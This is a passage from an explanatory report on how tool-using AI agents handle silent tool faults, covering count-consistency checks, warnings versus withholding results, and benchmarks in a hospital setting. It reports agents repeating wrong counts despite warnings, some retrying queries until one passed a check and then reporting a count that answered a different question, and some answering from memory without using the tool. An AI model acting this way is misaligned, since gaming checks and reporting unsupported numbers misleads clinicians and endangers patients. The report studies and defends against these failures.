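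- patients who take warfarin and are over 75
- patients who take warfarin and are not over 75
- patients who take warfarin

The first two must add up to the third. In general, if *N* is the count the API returns, *A* stands for the other conditions and *C* is the condition under test:

*N*(*A* and *C*) + *N*(*A* and not *C*) = *N*(*A*)

Suppose 40 patients take warfarin and 12 of them are over 75. The table shows what the check would find with a working API and with four faulty ones.

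| What the API does | Over 75 | Not over 75 | All on warfarin | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | 12 | 28 | 40 | 12 + 28 = 40, passes |
| Ignores the age condition | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 + 40 ≠ 40, fails |
| Never reports more than 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 + 5 ≠ 5, fails |
| Adds one to every count | 13 | 29 | 41 | 13 + 29 ≠ 41, fails |
| Treats 75-year-olds as over 75 | 14 | 26 | 40 | 14 + 26 = 40, passes |

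The identity can't detect the last API's wrong answer, because the API makes the same mistake each time. The harness also has to test every condition in turn, because testing only age would miss an API that ignored the warfarin condition.

The identity holds only if each patient either meets the condition or doesn't. If two of the 40 have no recorded age, the condition takes the unknown value from three-valued logic for them. They may then appear in neither of the first two counts, and the check will fail even though the API works. A patient admitted between two of the queries can also cause a false alarm.

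### Warning the agent or withholding the number

Dip and colleagues built a test in which agents had to use an API to count how many of a catalogue's 400 records matched two or three conditions. Six kinds of fault made the API return plausible but wrong counts, and repeating the request gave the same count. They tested seven open models with different protections. The "no fault" column shows how often the models were right when the API worked.

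| What the harness did | Wrong | Correct | No count given | Correct with no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Warned that the count had failed the check | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warned, and allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| Withheld the count | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

The warning alone had little effect, although the agents noticed it. With an earlier version of the warning, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, but the agents still gave the number. The 70.1% somewhat overstates the danger for human readers, because a doctor who reads the warning with the number is better off than one who reads only the number. A program that extracts only the number gets no benefit from the warning.

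Allowing agents to give no answer helped far more, but the share of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. The agents also needed evidence to decide when to withhold an answer. When a prompt allowed "cannot be determined" without any check, 73.3% of answers were still wrong because the agents had no reason to doubt one count more than another.

An AI judge that saw only the request and the reply had the same limitation. The harness blocked every count the judge flagged as unreliable, but 70.8% of answers were still wrong. When the judge also saw the results of the extra queries, blocking left 6.1% of answers wrong. When the harness instead passed on that judge's verdict as advice, 71.2% were still wrong.

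Three frontier models, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series, made the same mistake when unguarded.

| Wrong answers under silent faults | No guard | Warning | Warning with permission | Count withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

Sol did worst of the three models with no guard and best with a warning, so a model's performance in one condition doesn't reliably predict its performance in the other. Telling the models to run the count check themselves cut wrong answers to 4.5%, but they then answered only 20.4% of the fault-free tasks correctly, down from 92.1%. When the harness ran the check and withheld failed counts, they answered 98.1% of those tasks correctly. Outsiders can't recalculate these results because the runs took place on an internal platform at Genentech,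 where the research began, and the company doesn't release the logs.

Withholding means fewer answers. At a 25% fault rate, Dip and colleagues calculate that the open models would answer 67% of tasks with withholding, and 3.3% of those answers would be wrong. With no guard they would answer 90%, with 24.6% wrong. Per 100 tasks, that is about 65 correct answers and 2 wrong ones with withholding, compared with 68 correct and 22 wrong without it. Losing 3 correct answers to avoid 20 wrong ones is a very good trade for a hospital, provided somebody can look up the answers the agent didn't give.

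The 1.7% applies only to faults that the check can detect. The team later wrote six new kinds of fault and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong counts fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, but correct counts also fell, from 38.9% to 19.0%. Most of the remaining wrong counts came from faults that kept the identity true.

The harness can also try to recover the right number by counting another way. On the faults it was designed for, this automatic repair got 57.3% of counts right and 3.0% wrong. On the new faults, it returned 102 wrong counts in 216 tasks, and 49 of those were repairs marked as verified. A false "verified" misleads the reader just as the false "none found" does in the hospital's briefing.

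### Turning a silent fault into an error

A different check did better on real APIs. The team gave agents documentation for nine public research APIs with one filter misnamed. Without checks, the open models gave a wrong count 89.8% of the time and a correct one 3.5%. The harness compared each request with the API's published list of parameters and rejected any filter that wasn't on it. With the full set of checks, 21.3% of counts were wrong and 69.5% were correct, and the parameter check alone did about as well.

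Here the agents recovered instead of giving up, because the parameter check rejected the call before it returned a wrong number, and they could correct the name and try again. The check can't catch a badly written value in a valid filter. When the documentation for iNaturalist, a database of wildlife sightings, gave the wrong date format, every answer was wrong with the parameter check alone. A second check changed the filter's value to see whether the count changed too. With that check added, 20.0% of answers were wrong, but only 2.9% were correct.

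The hospital can use the same approach for its own tools. If the kidney lookup returns "[REDACTED]" or an empty field with a success code, the wrapper should turn that into an error before the model reads it. Sethi and colleagues propose this as future work, and their results suggest it would help, but they haven't tested it.

### Why the status line worked and the warning didn't

The results seem to conflict. A short instruction nearly eliminated dishonest answers in one experiment, but in the other, 70.1% of answers were wrong even with an explicit warning.

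The difference may depend on whether the agent still has a value it can repeat. A declared error with no value gives it nothing to pass on, whereas a warning next to "40 patients" still includes a number that looks like an answer. The high rate for "[REDACTED]" and the low rate for replies that stopped short also fit this interpretation, as does the second experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, in which partial data led to about twice as many fabrications as a denial did.

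Dip and colleagues have more direct evidence. In one version of their experiment, the harness accepted only counts that had passed the check but left the failed count visible. The open models then gave wrong answers 8.8% of the time, compared with 1.7% when the harness removed the failed count. About half of those wrong answers came from agents that kept trying new queries until one passed the check, then reported its count even though that query answered a different question. Among the frontier models, 33.9% of answers were wrong when the failed count was visible.

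Permission to declare failure is probably part of the explanation too. The status line gave the model that option, but the plain warning didn't, and wrong answers fell to 18.2% once the prompt included it. The message that replaced a withheld count also included it, so withholding the count doesn't fully explain the 1.7% rate.

No experiment has separated these explanations on the same tasks and models. An experiment could do so by showing or removing the failed count, with and without the status line. For now, the safer design removes the number and allows failure as an answer.

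### When to withhold and when to warn

A harness can rarely run a check as strong as the count identity. Many tools allow only learned checks, which test for patterns that held in earlier good replies, such as "the price is positive" or "the discharge date follows the admission date". A new reply can break such a pattern and still be good.

Dip and colleagues therefore vary the response with the reliability of the check. If a result fails, the harness sends the same request once more. If it fails again, the harness estimates how often the check raises a false alarm:

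estimated false-alarm rate = 1 / (*n* + 2)

The estimated false-alarm rate is 1/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of good replies on which the pattern held. A pattern that held 30 times gets an estimate of about 3%, and one that held 98 times gets 1%. When a pattern fails, the harness withholds the value if the estimate is 1% or less and otherwise shows it with a warning. The harness treats exact checks, such as the count identity, as having no false alarms, so it always withholds the value when one fails.

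The rule is sensible, but the experiments tested only part of it. No learned check had held on more than 52 good replies, so the learned checks triggered only warnings. When the team had them trigger withholding instead, agents completed 32.1% of tasks, compared with 33.5% with warnings. This small difference is not strong evidence for either approach.

The cutoff also does not account for how common real faults are. Even at a 1% false-alarm rate, most withheld values may be correct if faults are rare, as with the false alarms about the allergy checker. The hospital could count how often its tools fail before it lets a learned check withhold anything.

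The cutoff doesn't depend on how much harm a wrong result could do, either. Like the guardrail defaults described earlier, it is the same for every tool. If a doubtful kidney result will be used to set a dose of gentamicin, the hospital should probably withhold the result even at an estimated false-alarm rate of 3%, and have someone phone the laboratory. If the same result appears in a routine briefing, a warning is enough.

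The single retry also needs care when the tool takes an action rather than looking something up. On a benchmark of multi-step tasks, when a fault affected only the first call, sending every call twice completed 60.4% of tasks, compared with 47.6% for the harness's own checks. But it also repeated bookings, payments and messages about 2.4 times per run. In the hospital, the harness could safely retry a lookup, but a repeated drug order could give a patient two doses.

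### Benchmarks that give honesty a zero

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, tested agents that reach their tools through servers using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. They put a program between agent and server that could delay, drop or alter replies, or replace them with errors. To get a realistic mix of faults, they classified 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes in public MCP projects. Explicit errors made up about 71% of the mix, and most faults were permanent.

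The study covered 1,350 runs across 25 tasks, using three agent frameworks and two sizes of the same open model. An AI judge's average score for task completion fell from 8.08 out of 10 without faults to 3.23 with them. The 120-billion-parameter model kept no larger share of its fault-free score than the 20-billion-parameter model, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage. Agents built with LangChain seemed to lose less than the others, but the evidence is only suggestive. The comparison is also less fair because agents on one of the other two frameworks met nearly four times as many faults per run as the LangChain agents.

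These scores measure how much of the task the agent completed, and an agent can get no credit for being honest about a failure. When a mapping tool failed, one agent told the user it couldn't run the search and offered to try another approach. It scored 0 on every measure. Another agent did a set of unit conversions from memory without calling its tool and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for its use of tools.

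The second kind of answer appeared in 27 of the 450 runs with faults, and almost as often in runs without them, so faults weren't the main cause. A model may well convert units correctly from memory, but it can't give a correct kidney result that way because it never received the patient's blood test.

Iannillo and colleagues note that their scoring doesn't separate an agent that correctly reports an unavailable tool from one that fails to use it. They also report a second score that gives no credit for answers without tool evidence. This deals with the unit conversions but still gives zero to the agent that correctly reports the outage. If the hospital chooses between agents by task completion alone, it could pick one that hides outages. During the trial, the hospital should switch off the kidney lookup and give full marks to an agent that tells the doctor the result is unavailable.
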